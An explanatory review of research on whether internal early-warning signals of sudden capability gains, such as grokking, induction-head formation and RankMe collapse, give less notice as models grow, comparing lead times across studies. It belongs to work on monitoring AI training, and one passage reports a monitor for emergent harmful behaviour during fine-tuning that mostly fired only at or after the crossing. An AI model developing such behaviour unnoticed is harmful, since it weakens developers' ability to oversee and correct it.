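# Do early warnings of sudden capability changes shrink as AI models grow?

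## Sudden capability changes and what counts as an early warning

A sudden capability change occurs when a neural network, the kind of model behind current AI systems, goes quickly from failing at a task to succeeding. For example, a language model may fail to add three-digit numbers for most of its training and then learn the skill within a short stretch. Such changes make it hard for developers to predict what a model will be able to do, which matters most for abilities that could cause harm. Researchers have therefore looked inside networks for measurable changes that come before an ability shows in behaviour and might serve as an early warning. Most of this work uses networks far smaller than commercial ones, and nobody has settled whether developers would get more notice, less, or the same with larger models.

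### What researchers can measure during training

A network's behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Some models in this literature have only about 150,000 parameters, while GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learns by predicting the next one. At each training step, the model makes predictions on a batch of examples, a formula combines its errors into one number, the loss, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss. Researchers can measure progress through training in steps or in tokens, but two runs with the same number of steps have processed the same number of tokens only if their batches are the same size. During training, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, which researchers can load later to examine the model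 as it was at that point.

When a model processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, that hold intermediate results. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read a piece of information from those activations, such as the correct answer to a sum. Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, trained six small models on eight tasks and ran probes on most of them. Just before the smallest model learned to reverse a string of five digits, it got 2% of the strings right, while a probe on its activations picked the correct token 83% of the time. That comparison favors the probe, since the model had to get the whole string right and the probe only one token at a time. Probes can also score well on some tasks when the network's parameters are still random. Even so, the activations can contain information about an answer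 before the model can use it.

### Changes between models and changes within a run

The term "sudden change" is used for two different events. One appears when researchers compare finished models of different sizes. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of three-digit addition in the GPT-3 family. Every version with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of the sums right, while the 13-billion version got 8% and the 175-billion version got 80%. Loss falls smoothly and predictably as models grow. It can do so even when performance on one task jumps, because any single task is a tiny part of everything a model predicts. Some of the jump may also come from all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for a sum with one wrong digit.

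The other kind of sudden change happens within a single training run, as when a model fails a task at step 5,000 and succeeds at step 6,000. Monitoring a model's internals mainly concerns this kind of change, because an alarm requires measurements over time. The GPT-3 figures do not show when in training the largest version learned to add, or how quickly. A researcher can test the effect of model size by comparing how much warning a signal gives during the training of a small model and during that of a larger one.

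### Grokking

Grokking is a sudden rise in a network's accuracy on new examples long after it has memorised its training examples. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported it in *Grokking*, and it became the standard laboratory example of sudden learning. They trained a small network on half of the table of division modulo 97, a form of arithmetic in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. The network had memorised that half almost perfectly before step 1,000. Its accuracy on the other half barely improved until about step 100,000 and came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. This makes grokking hard for an observer to anticipate. As Xu (2026) points out in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, a network with perfect training accuracy and poor test accuracy might be about to generalise or might never do so.

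A network can make gradual progress toward a solution while its error stays flat. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) found this in a task where the network sees a string of bits and must report whether an odd or even number of ones falls in a few particular positions, without knowing which positions count. A partly correct guess about the positions doesn't reduce error, so error stays near chance for most of training and then drops sharply. If the network were searching at random, a few runs should succeed early, but none did in a million trials. The largest change in any weight since the start of training also revealed gradual progress while the error curve was still flat. The paper uses the term "progress measure" for a quantity like this, which is computed from the network's internal state and predicts the time to success.

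Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, went further and worked out what a grokking network was building. Their network learned addition modulo 113. The finished version turned each number into a rotation around a circle, at five particular frequencies, and added numbers by combining rotations. Knowing this, the researchers went back through training and measured how well the network did when they kept only those frequencies, and how much it lost when they removed them. Training fell into three periods:

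- Up to about epoch 1,400 the network memorised its examples. (An epoch is one pass through the training data, which in this experiment was also one step.)
- From 1,400 to 9,400 the rotation mechanism formed, while the ordinary loss on both old and new examples stayed flat.
- From 9,400 to 14,000 the network shed its memorised answers, and loss on new examples suddenly dropped.

The mechanism formed over roughly 8,000 epochs while the usual curves showed no sign of it. But the researchers could compute their measures only because they had already studied the finished network and knew which five frequencies to look for. They also wrote that they had no general way to predict when the change would happen.

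### Induction heads

The standard example in language models is the induction head. An attention head is a component that lets a model use earlier tokens while it processes the current one. An induction head continues repeated sequences. If "Ada" was followed by "Byron" earlier in a text and "Ada" appears again, the head raises the probability of "Byron". Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, described how two heads in different layers do this together. The head in the earlier layer, called a previous-token head, attaches to each token a record of the token before it, so "Byron" carries a record of "Ada". When "Ada" appears again, the induction head in the later layer finds the token with that record and copies it. Ordinary one-layer models never develop this mechanism because it needs two layers.

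Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training. In those with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. In the same window, the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text, and the loss curve showed a small bump. The heads give no advance warning of the ability, since the two arrive together. The larger models also had only about 15 checkpoints, too few to separate events that happen close together.

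The previous-token head is a better candidate for a warning, because the induction head depends on it. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, checked the order of events in Pythia, a family of openly released language models with many saved checkpoints. After 1.07 billion training tokens, the previous-token score had reached 0.37, about ten times its baseline, while the induction score was 0.019 and the models gained almost nothing from repetition. By the next checkpoint he examined, the induction score and the gain from repetition had both risen sharply.

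### From precursor to alarm

A precursor is a measurable change inside a model that comes before a capability shows in its behaviour. The previous-token head and the rotation mechanism in the grokking network both fit this definition. Researchers have proposed many others, from the geometry of activations to critical slowing down, which is the slow recovery from disturbances that some systems show near a tipping point. But this definition is easy to meet. One of Billa's precursors is the low point of RankMe, a measure of how many dimensions a model's internal representations effectively use. RankMe fell sharply within the first 1,000 steps on every task he tried, so its low point comes before anything the model learns much later. Billa concludes that the measure can indicate that a capability is coming, but not when it will come relative to others.

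A warning needs a rule that someone could apply during training, such as Howe's, which raises an alarm when the previous-token score in the first layer reaches 0.10. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of AI models, nearly all the evidence falls short of this standard. In most studies, researchers take a finished model, work out which signal mattered, and then trace it back through saved checkpoints.

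Scoring an alarm also requires knowing when the change happened. The acquisition step is the training step at which a model first passes a fixed threshold of success on a task and stays above it. Billa requires 50% accuracy at three checkpoints in a row, and Xu requires 98% at three evaluations in a row. The model has to stay above the threshold because accuracy can fluctuate when training is fast. The threshold has to be fixed because a moving one is fragile. When Howe first set it at half of each run's highest score, a single outlier late in one run spoiled the measurement.

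Whether a signal counts as an early warning can depend heavily on the criterion used to date the capability change. In Billa's experiments, the probability that models gave to correct answers passed its halfway mark 3 to 15 times earlier than accuracy passed 50%. When the probability passed that mark, accuracy was typically between 0% and 15%. A signal that appears well before accuracy passes 50% could easily appear after the probability has passed its halfway mark.

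With both dates in hand, the lead time is a subtraction:

lead time = acquisition step − alarm step

Checkpoint spacing limits how precisely anyone can measure an early warning's lead. Billa saved a checkpoint every 100 steps up to step 10,000, every 500 up to step 50,000, and every 2,000 after that. A lead of 300 steps would be easy to see early in his runs but could fall between checkpoints later.

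A false alarm is an alarm in a run where the capability never appears. To count false alarms, a researcher needs runs in which the capability cannot appear, since a run that stopped too soon might have developed it with more training. Howe created such runs either by removing all repetition from the training text, so that learning induction would not help the model predict the text, or by using one-layer models, which cannot learn induction.

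A late alarm fires during or after the change, so it detects the change without giving advance notice. It can still rank runs accurately by when they change. Howe trained 30 small models that differed only in their random starting point and compared his previous-token alarm with one based on the loss. Both alarms ranked the runs from earliest to latest almost perfectly, with the same correlation of 0.977. But the previous-token alarm came a median of 975 steps before the change, compared with 50 for the loss alarm, which in the worst case came 25 steps after the change. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) gives an example from further training of existing models, using a 6% rate of harmful behaviour as the threshold. Among the 24 runs with both an alarm and a crossing, the alarm came before the crossing in 4, at the crossing in 16, and afterwards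 in 4. The median lead time was therefore zero, though such a monitor may still be useful for stopping a run.

### Lead in steps and lead as a share

Suppose a signal inside a small model crosses its threshold at step 8,000 and the model acquires a capability at step 10,000. The warning's lead is 2,000 steps, or 20% of the steps the model took to acquire the capability. Suppose also that a larger model learns the same task in half as many steps. The table shows three things that could happen to the warning.

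| Invented case | Alarm | Acquisition | Lead in steps | Lead as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 8,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 20% |
| Larger model, both times halve | 4,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 20% |
| Larger model, signal moves closer to the change | 4,500 | 5,000 | 500 | 10% |
| Larger model, lead in steps stays fixed | 3,000 | 5,000 | 2,000 | 40% |

On some tasks, a larger model can realistically acquire an ability in about half as many training steps. Billa's smallest model, with 405,000 parameters, learned a medium-difficulty version of modular arithmetic at step 6,500, while his largest, with 151 million, learned it at step 3,500. Model size barely changes when other abilities appear. Howe found that induction appeared at about 2.1 billion tokens in all three Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters.

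Measuring the lead in steps shows how long a developer has to react. A 500-step lead is little use to someone who saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. Measuring it as a share of the training up to the change better shows whether a signal keeps the same relative timing when learning speeds up or slows down. When Howe halved the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the parameters, the gap between alarm and capability grew to 2.27 times its length, so a forecast of "975 steps from now" would have failed. The lead held up well as a share, with the alarm coming at a median of 84% of the way to the capability across 80 runs with different settings, leaving a lead of about 16%. All of those runs used small models of similar size.

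Xu found a somewhat different pattern in grokking networks, using a signal based on how much the result of two training updates depends on their order. He fitted the lead time to a power law:

lead time = C × (acquisition step)^α

If the exponent α were 1, the warning would stay a constant share of learning time, and if it were 0, the warning would stay a constant number of steps. Xu measured an exponent of about 1.18 on a task that turns simple commands into sequences of actions. With that exponent, halving the learning time would shorten the warning by both measures, from the hypothetical 2,000 steps to roughly 880 and from 20% of learning time to about 18%. But Xu sped up learning by raising the learning rate while keeping model size fixed, and a larger model may learn faster for other reasons.

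The disagreement is about which row of the table describes larger models. If notice shrinks only when measured in training steps, developers can make up much of the loss by checking more often. If it also shrinks as a share, the signal comes closer to the change and frequent checks recover less. Notice may not shrink at all for tasks that stay difficult. At the larger sizes, Billa's models learned easy tasks such as copying so early that he could find no gap between signal and success. On hard tasks, the signal came first at every size he tested. A task that is hard for a small model can be easy for a large one, so a task may lose its warning as models grow, while new, harder tasks gain one.

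## The case that larger models give less warning

Billa's study provides the most direct evidence that warnings shrink. It follows one signal through the training of six transformers, the type of network behind current language models, the largest about 370 times the size of the smallest. Each model was trained on eight tasks at once: copying, reversing and sorting lists of digits, comparing two numbers, telling whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones, addition, multiplication, and modular arithmetic. Every task had three levels of difficulty, so addition ran from one-digit to three-digit numbers. The model learned the task in 142 of the 144 combinations of task, level and model, as early as step 100 and as late as step 56,000. Both exceptions involved two-digit multiplication. The smallest model never reached 50% accuracy on it, and Billa stopped training the largest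 at step 18,000, before he expected it to learn.

Billa also examined three Pythia models, with 160 million, 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters. The first version of his paper, from February 2026, covered only five of the six sizes and reached a different conclusion about Pythia than the revised version.

### What RankMe measures

Billa tried five internal measures but computed only RankMe at all six sizes, so his evidence about size rests on that measure alone. Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues introduced it in *RankMe* (2022) for image models that learn without labels. They proposed it as a way to choose between training runs when no labelled test data exist, not as an early warning. Across 110 models, they found that a higher RankMe generally went with better performance. They advised using it only to compare runs of the same training method, since the number of dimensions is only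 one of the things that affect performance.

To compute RankMe for a task, Billa gives the model 200 examples of that task and records the activations in its last layer. This produces a table with one row per example. A standard piece of linear algebra, the singular value decomposition, splits the table into perpendicular directions and assigns each a singular value σ, which is large if the activations extend far along that direction. RankMe then measures how evenly the singular values are spread:

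RankMe = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ = σᵢ / Σ σⱼ

If 50 directions have equal singular values and the rest have singular values of zero, RankMe is 50. If one direction accounts for 90% of the sum of the singular values and ten others for 1% each, RankMe is about 1.7, although the activations vary along eleven directions.

A low RankMe therefore means that the model represents all the examples using mostly the same few directions, but it does not show whether those directions contain the answer. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, tested this on fully trained models, including the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia. That model scored 88% on SciQ, a multiple-choice benchmark, both before and after the researchers removed the ten strongest directions from its representations. When they kept only those ten,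 it scored 22%. The model hardly needed the strongest directions to answer, even though they weigh heavily in RankMe.

### Collapse, recovery and acquisition

RankMe fell sharply early in training in all of Billa's models. The fall took 200 to 1,000 steps, and a partial recovery followed. On the tasks that took longest to learn, accuracy rose only after the recovery had begun. The fall was largest in the layers nearest the output. It happened at about the same time in larger models as in smaller ones.

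The low point, which Billa calls the floor, differed between tasks. For modular arithmetic it was about 2 at every model size, which Billa connects with the circular mechanism that Nanda and colleagues found in their grokking network, since a circle needs two dimensions. For multiplication the floor was higher in larger models. Billa interprets the floor as the smallest number of dimensions a task requires. That is hard to reconcile with the fact that the models could not yet do modular arithmetic when they were at the floor. It also doesn't fit well with the finished network that Nanda and colleagues studied, which used five frequencies, each with its own circle.

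The collapse also occurs in much larger models. Li and colleagues found it in Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters and in the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2, another openly released language model. During this phase the models produced repetitive text that ignored the context. Then the representations expanded again, to two or three times as many dimensions, while the models memorised short word sequences from the training data. In a later phase the representations became more concentrated, and accuracy on factual questions rose. Li and colleagues did not test whether these phases come before particular abilities, but their results make it unlikely that larger models stop showing the collapse. If larger models give less warning by this measure, it is because success follows the collapse sooner.

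### Faster learning after a fixed signal

Larger models usually learn a task sooner. Billa's smallest model learned the hardest version of modular arithmetic at step 16,000, and his largest learned it at step 5,800. For one-digit multiplication, the step fell from 1,600 to 400.

Suppose a developer raises the alarm at step 1,000, when the collapse is over at every model size. This rule is an illustration, as Billa does not propose one. The table applies it to Billa's acquisition steps. Percentages give the lead as a share of the acquisition step.

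| Task | Smallest model learns it | Largest model learns it | Lead, smallest | Lead, largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular arithmetic, hardest level | 16,000 | 5,800 | 15,000 (94%) | 4,800 (83%) |
| Modular arithmetic, middle level | 6,500 | 3,500 | 5,500 (85%) | 2,500 (71%) |
| Two-digit addition | 5,700 | 2,600 | 4,700 (82%) | 1,600 (62%) |
| One-digit by two-digit multiplication | 6,900 | 3,400 | 5,900 (86%) | 2,400 (71%) |
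| One-digit multiplication | 1,600 | 400 | 600 (38%) | none |
| Reversing five digits | 700 | 400 | none | none |

If the alarm always comes at step c and the model acquires the ability at step T, the lead is T − c steps, or 1 − c/T as a share of learning time. When a larger model learns faster, T falls and the lead shrinks by both measures, losing one step for each step that T falls. Once T is below c, the alarm comes too late to give any warning, even if the model is checked more often.

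Easy tasks reached that point early. In the February version, RankMe gave a signal before acquisition on three of five easy tasks in each of the two smallest models, and on none of the five in models with 7.4, 25 and 85 million parameters. Part of this drop comes from the measurement, because at some of those sizes Billa had fewer than three usable checkpoints before the model learned the task and could not have seen a short lead. A developer with the same checkpoints would not have seen one either.

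Xu's grokking experiments found a similar pattern with a different signal and different tasks. He measured an exponent of 1.18 for turning commands into actions and 1.13 for a task with nested brackets. Both are above 1, the value at which the lead would stay a constant share of learning time. The middle level of modular arithmetic in the table corresponds to a higher exponent, about 1.27. Xu's effect is small, though, his bracket runs fit the power law less tightly than the others, and he never varied model size.

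### Dating the ability by probability

The loss of warning looks much worse under a different definition of success. Billa normally dates an ability by accuracy, which counts an answer only if every digit is right. A model with an 80% chance of getting each digit of a four-digit product right gets only about 41% of the products right (0.8⁴). The alternative is to date the ability from the halfway point of the rise in log-probability, the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer.

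By that standard, the share of hard tasks (addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication) with a precursor falls from 100% in the 405,000-parameter model to 22% in the 85-million-parameter model. With three tasks at three levels, 22% would be two cases out of nine.

The timing explains the drop. According to the February version, the log-probability for modular arithmetic passed its halfway point three to four times earlier than accuracy passed 50%. If the same ratio holds for the middle level, the halfway point falls between steps 1,600 and 2,200 in the smallest model, well after the collapse. In the 85-million-parameter model, which passed 50% accuracy at step 3,600, it falls between steps 900 and 1,200, just after the collapse ends.

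Because log-probability improves before accuracy, a signal that precedes the rise in accuracy gives less warning of the rise in log-probability. The February version incorrectly stated that the signal must precede the rise in log-probability by even more. The 22% figure in the revised version shows the reduced warning.

Billa prefers accuracy because the models still got few answers right at the halfway point. Accuracy is a sensible standard for an ability that matters only when it is reliable. Low accuracy is less reassuring when a user can try many times and check each result, since a model that succeeds once in ten attempts may already be useful. For such tasks, the 22% may be the more relevant number.

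### Smaller gains in the probes

Billa's linear probes provide separate evidence. As with the five-digit strings, the probes could often read the right token from the activations before the model could produce the whole answer. To find out how much of this came from training, he compared each probe's accuracy just before acquisition with its accuracy on an untrained network. In the February version, the average gain on the hard tasks was 14 percentage points at 405,000 parameters, 13 at 1.8 million, 9 at 7.4 million, 5 at 25 million and 7 at 85 million.

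Before the ability to do modular arithmetic appeared, the probe improved by 6 points in the smallest model but showed no net improvement in the 7.4-million-parameter and 85-million-parameter models.

Billa gives two reasons for the decline. Larger networks start with more readable activations even when their parameters are random: average probe accuracy on hard tasks is 57% at 85 million parameters and 50% at 405,000. They also learn the tasks sooner, which leaves less time for hidden progress to build up. He therefore denies that larger models do less hidden learning. But a smaller rise in probe accuracy is harder to notice, whatever its cause. The evidence is also thin, because each probe used only 200 examples, a fifth of them for testing, so a difference of two or three points could be chance.

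### Three-digit addition and the learning rates

Three-digit addition is an exception to this pattern. According to the revised version, the smallest model learned it at step 7,500 and the largest at step 13,000. An alarm at step 1,000 would therefore give 6,500 steps of warning for the smallest model and 12,000 for the largest.

The figure for the smallest model is doubtful, however. The February version gives step 19,500 for the same model and task, and so does another table in the revised version, from an experiment in which Billa froze some of the layers, for the run with nothing frozen. If 19,500 is right, larger models learned three-digit addition sooner, as they did the other hard tasks, and it is not an exception. But the February version has a smaller exception, because the 85-million model learned three-digit addition at step 11,000, later than the 25-million model, which learned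 it at step 6,300.

Differences between the two versions also suggest how much results vary from run to run. Both list the same batch size, learning rates and warm-up, yet the 85-million-parameter model learned two-digit addition at step 2,600 in one version and step 3,500 in the other. On the six-bit odd-or-even task, the 25-million-parameter model's acquisition step changed from 100 to 2,500 between versions. A gap of a thousand steps between neighbouring sizes may therefore reflect little more than this variation. The speed-up on the hardest modular arithmetic is far larger and appears in both versions.

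A more serious problem is that Billa changed the learning rate along with model size. He trained the three smaller models with a peak learning rate of 0.0003 and the three larger ones with 0.0001. A lower learning rate usually slows learning, and Howe found that halving it more than doubled the gap between his alarm and the appearance of the ability. This would have lengthened the leads in Billa's larger models, so the real loss of warning with size could be greater than he measured. But large networks often train poorly at high learning rates, so the lower rate may have helped the larger models learn.

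Comparing only models with the same learning rate avoids this problem. Among the three smaller models, the acquisition step for middle-level modular arithmetic fell from 6,500 to 5,000 as the number of parameters grew 18-fold. Among the three larger ones, it fell only from 3,600 to 3,500 over a sixfold increase. Nearly half of the total drop occurred between the models with 7.4 and 25 million parameters, which had different learning rates. Size had a clearer effect on one-digit by two-digit multiplication, where the step fell from 6,900 to 4,700 among the smaller models and from 4,100 to 3,400 among the larger ones. Larger models learned these tasks sooner, but the effect of size alone is weaker than a comparison of the smallest and largest models suggests.

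### Difficulty relative to capacity

Billa does not conclude that warnings disappear as models grow. He thinks the gap depends on how hard a task is for the particular model, so a gap that closes on one task should open again on a harder one. If he is right, developers would lose warnings mainly for abilities that their models pick up easily, and would keep them for abilities at the edge of what a model can do, which are often the ones they most want to know about.

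He supports this with two results. When he dates abilities by accuracy, he finds that the collapse comes before acquisition on every hard task, although one of his tables gives 89%, or eight cases out of nine, at 25 and 85 million parameters. The exception may be one-digit multiplication, because larger models learned it while the collapse was still under way.

The other result comes from Billa's tests of the Pythia models. He used seven sets of prompts covering grammar, word analogies, arithmetic, learning from examples, factual recall, simple deduction and general text. He classes all seven as easy for these models and found no precursor gap on any of them. On a harder logical deduction task that he added later, he reports a gap of about 49,000 steps. The 2.8-billion-parameter model reached 50% on this task only at step 143,000, the end of training.

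The result on hard tasks is weaker than it looks, because Billa sorted tasks into easy and hard by when models learned them relative to the collapse. He counted a task as easy if models usually learned it during the collapse or shortly afterwards, and as hard if they learned it later. The collapse therefore precedes success on hard tasks almost by definition. A fair test of his view would need a measure of difficulty that does not depend on timing, such as the number of digits or the highest accuracy that models of a given size ever reach.

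This view still supports much of the case that warnings shrink, because it implies that the warning for any fixed task will disappear once models are large enough. Whether developers lose warning overall depends on whether the abilities that concern them stay hard for larger models, since an ability that is dangerous in itself remains dangerous when it becomes easy.

### The 49,000-step lead

Billa reports only one precursor lead for a language model of more than a billion parameters, the gap on logical deduction, so it matters how he calculated it. He seems to have counted 49,000 steps from step 1,000, when RankMe had begun to recover, to step 50,000, when the model's accuracy was 24%. If the signal came around step 1,000 and the model acquired the ability at step 143,000, the lead would be about 142,000 steps.

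One possible reason is that Billa dates abilities in Pythia by log-probability, since accuracy is not well defined for all of his benchmarks. But he rejected log-probability for the small models because it marked an ability as present when the model still failed most of the time, as a model with 24% accuracy does. Elsewhere he used an accuracy rule that requires three checkpoints in a row above 50%. Under that rule, the 2.8-billion-parameter model cannot have acquired logical deduction, because training ended as it reached the threshold.

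Both ways of counting give a lead of 98% or 99% of the time up to the chosen endpoint. The start of the interval is also imprecise. Pythia's developers saved checkpoints at steps that double up to 512, then at every multiple of 1,000, so a recovery that Billa dates to step 1,000 could have begun at any point after step 512. An error of a few hundred steps hardly affects a lead of 49,000 steps, but it would obscure any short lead on an easy benchmark.

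### A signal that comes at the same time for every task

In both the case for shrinkage and Billa's reply, the collapse counts as a warning about a particular ability. But it comes early on every task, which gives little support for that reading. In the February version, RankMe on the seven benchmarks was also lowest early in Pythia's training, between steps 32 and 256 in both the 160-million and the 410-million model. A lead counted from such a signal mostly measures how late the model learned the task, so counting from a fixed point such as step 1,000 would give the same notice. Logical deduction has a long lead because the model took most of training to learn it, and copying has none because models learn to copy almost at once.

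The depth of the collapse predicts when a model will learn a task little better than the collapse's date does. In the February version, Billa checked whether RankMe's lowest value could predict which of two tasks a model would learn first. It was right for 93% of pairs with one easy and one hard task, where the difficulty labels alone give the answer. For pairs of easy tasks, it was right 52% of the time, about the same as guessing. When a pair's order changed between model sizes, it predicted the direction of the change in only 26% of cases. The speed of the recovery did not predict the order either.

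The training schedule may explain the common timing. Developers usually start with a very low learning rate and raise it over a warm-up period. Li and colleagues found that the collapse coincides with the warm-up. Billa used a warm-up of 1,000 steps at all six sizes, and his collapses fall within it. If the warm-up determines when the collapse happens, the shrinking leads in the table result from Billa's choice to use the same warm-up at every size. Researchers could check this by training the same model with warm-ups of different lengths.

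Billa also tested whether the collapse contributes to learning. In the smallest model, which has two layers, he froze one layer at a time for the first 1,000 steps. Freezing the layer nearest the output delayed three-digit addition from step 19,500 to step 33,500, while freezing the other layer brought it forward to step 11,500. This fits the idea that early changes near the output matter. But in a six-layer model, freezing either the first or the last layer made three-digit addition arrive somewhat earlier, by nearly the same amount.

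The 410-million-parameter Pythia model went through the same collapse on logical deduction as the 2.8-billion model but never kept the skill, so an alarm based on the collapse would have fired for both. A signal that can appear without the ability following needs to be tested on runs that never learn the ability, as Howe did for induction heads. It is also unclear whether the 410-million result is typical. Researchers could test this using runs released by van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), who trained each of five Pythia sizes up to 410 million parameters nine more times, with a different random starting point for each run. They cited earlier findings that such small differences can change training results significantly.

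### The February result on Pythia

In the February version, Billa applied a stricter test to Pythia. He compared changes in RankMe between checkpoints with changes in performance, and looked for the time shift at which the two matched best. RankMe counted as a precursor only if its changes came first and the correlation was stronger than 0.3. He found no consistent warning. RankMe changed after performance in the 160-million-parameter model, and the order varied by benchmark in the 410-million-parameter model.

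The prompt sets were small, which makes this negative result less certain. RankMe cannot exceed the number of prompts, and the test of learning from examples used only 16. At the time, Billa blamed a mismatch between his prompts and the training data. His small models had trained on the tasks he measured, while Pythia had trained on general text with no clear boundaries between tasks. In the revised version, he instead attributes the missing signals to the benchmarks being easy. He also counts a signal as a precursor if its main transition, such as RankMe's low point, comes before the ability. An early collapse passes that test for any ability that a model learns late. The change from a negative to a positive result on Pythia therefore depends on one additional task and a more lenient test.

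The February version also contains a result that counts against the newer explanation. The 2.8-billion-parameter model became much better at arithmetic around step 65,000, nearly halfway through training. Billa examined 17 checkpoints between steps 50,000 and 80,000 and found no change in RankMe that set arithmetic apart from the general decline across benchmarks. A task that the model improves at so late is hard to call easy, yet the revised version lists arithmetic among the easy benchmarks. The early collapse would have preceded the improvement by some 64,000 steps, but a developer watching RankMe around step 65,000 would have had no sign that arithmetic was about to improve.

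## Why size could hide a warning or shorten it

Billa's warnings came with less lead time in larger models because his alarm went off at about the same training step in every model, while larger models usually learned sooner. Size could also hide a signal among unrelated activity, bring the change on too fast for a signal to build up, make the change more abrupt, or leave a lead too short to measure. Most of these ideas come from physics, climate science and ecology, and researchers have tested only some of them in neural networks.

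### Faster learning

Experiments on small networks confirm that larger models can grok sooner, but they disagree widely about how much sooner. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained small transformers on division modulo various prime numbers. They changed only the width of the layers and the prime, and trained each combination from ten random starting points. The number of epochs a model needed to reach 99% accuracy on unseen examples fell roughly as

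generalisation time ∝ P^(−1.11)

where P is the number of parameters. Doubling the parameters therefore cut the time by slightly more than half. The models behind this fit had between about 20,000 and 400,000 parameters.

Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, found a much weaker effect in simpler networks without attention. Across 384 combinations of settings, grokking time fell as width^(−0.27). His widest network had almost ten times as many parameters as his narrowest, and by this formula it would grok in about 31% less time. Song and Ye's formula implies that the same growth would cut grokking time to a twelfth. Kataria's estimate is rough, since he tried only three widths and ran each combination once.

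Other settings mattered more in his experiments. Doubling the share of examples used for training cut grokking time to about a quarter. Doubling weight decay, which shrinks a network's parameters towards zero during training, cut it by about a third. If developers change the data or the settings along with size, as Billa did with the learning rate, the lead may change for reasons that have little to do with size.

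The studies may disagree because their networks were not equally close to the limit of what they could store. *Glassy dynamics near the interpolation transition in deep recurrent networks* (2024) reports that networks trained on chorales learned more slowly as they became narrower, and the trend pointed to an infinite learning time at the smallest width that could fit the music perfectly. A little extra width therefore shortens learning a lot near such a limit, but only slightly far above it. Many of Song and Ye's models were near the limit for their tasks, and most of Kataria's were probably further above it.

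Depth has a less regular effect. Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, found that networks of depth 2 generalised an average of 72,000 steps after memorising. At depth 4, none of five runs grokked within 400,000 steps. At depth 8, three of five runs grokked, with an average delay of about 33,000 steps. However, the depth-8 networks were also wider and had extra components that stabilise training.

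Faster learning can close the interval in which a warning sign appears. In grokking, that interval is the plateau between memorising and generalising. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, tracked how evenly a network's activations spread over different directions. In every run on three arithmetic tasks, this measure fell below a threshold before the network generalised, by 1,020 steps on average. But the plateau in Kataria's runs lasted anywhere from 100 steps to more than 100,000, and the shortest plateaus would not leave room for a 1,020-step lead.

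In Song and Ye's results, increasing model size over a certain range creates the interval that a grokking precursor needs, rather than closing it. Their smallest successful models had no plateau, because they generalised before they had finished memorising. As models grew, memorising sped up more than generalising did, and a plateau appeared. With arithmetic modulo 107, at least one of ten runs had no delay at 137,000 parameters, while all ten had one at 145,000.

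The plateau might disappear again in much larger models. In Song and Ye's formulas, memorising time levels off at about three epochs while generalising time keeps falling, so for modulus 113 the two times would be equal again at around 5 million parameters. That is far outside the fitted range, and Song and Ye say their experiments do not establish this second crossing.

The length of the plateau may also depend more on how large a model's weights are than on how many it has. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) explains the plateau as the time weight decay takes to shrink the weights from their size after memorising to a threshold at which the network generalises. Across 49 runs, the predicted and measured delays had a correlation of 0.91. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) reports a steeper relationship, in which weights 10% larger relative to a critical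 value roughly double the grokking time. On either account, two models with different numbers of weights could have equally long plateaus if their weights had equally far to shrink.

Faster learning can also reduce notice as a share of learning time. In Xu's runs on turning commands into actions, notice fell from 97% of learning time at the lowest learning rate to 53% at the highest, with model size held fixed.

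### Critical slowing down

The next mechanism, masking, concerns signals based on critical slowing down. Suppose a system rests in a stable state while some outside condition slowly changes. As the condition nears the point where the stable state disappears, the pull back towards that state weakens, and the system takes longer to recover from small disturbances. Random disturbances then build up before they can die out, which raises the system's variance and its autocorrelation (how closely each measurement resembles the previous one).

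Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2026), in *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*, start from a standard equation for such a tipping point:

dX = −(X² + λ) dt + σ dW

Here X is the state of the system, λ is the slowly changing condition, and σ dW is random noise. While λ is negative, the system has a stable state at X = √|λ|, which disappears when λ reaches zero. Small disturbances die out at a rate of 2√|λ|. If |λ| falls to a hundredth of its earlier value, recovery takes ten times as long. The variance is σ² divided by twice the recovery rate:

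Var(X) = σ² / (4√|λ|)

It grows without limit as λ approaches zero. This signal appeals to people who monitor complicated systems because they can look for the rise without knowing what causes the change.

Small neural networks do show critical slowing down, though not in the form an alarm would need. Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, studied penalties that discourage a network from relying on misleading features. At a critical penalty strength, a feature disappears from the trained network. Near that strength, their theory predicts that the network takes longer to recover from a small change to its parameters:

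steps to recover 90% ≈ 2.3 / (learning rate × smallest curvature)

The curvature measures how steeply the loss rises around the point where training has settled. It falls to zero at the critical penalty strength, so training slows near that strength. This slowing appears across finished networks trained with different penalties, but a developer watching a single run would need it to appear over time.

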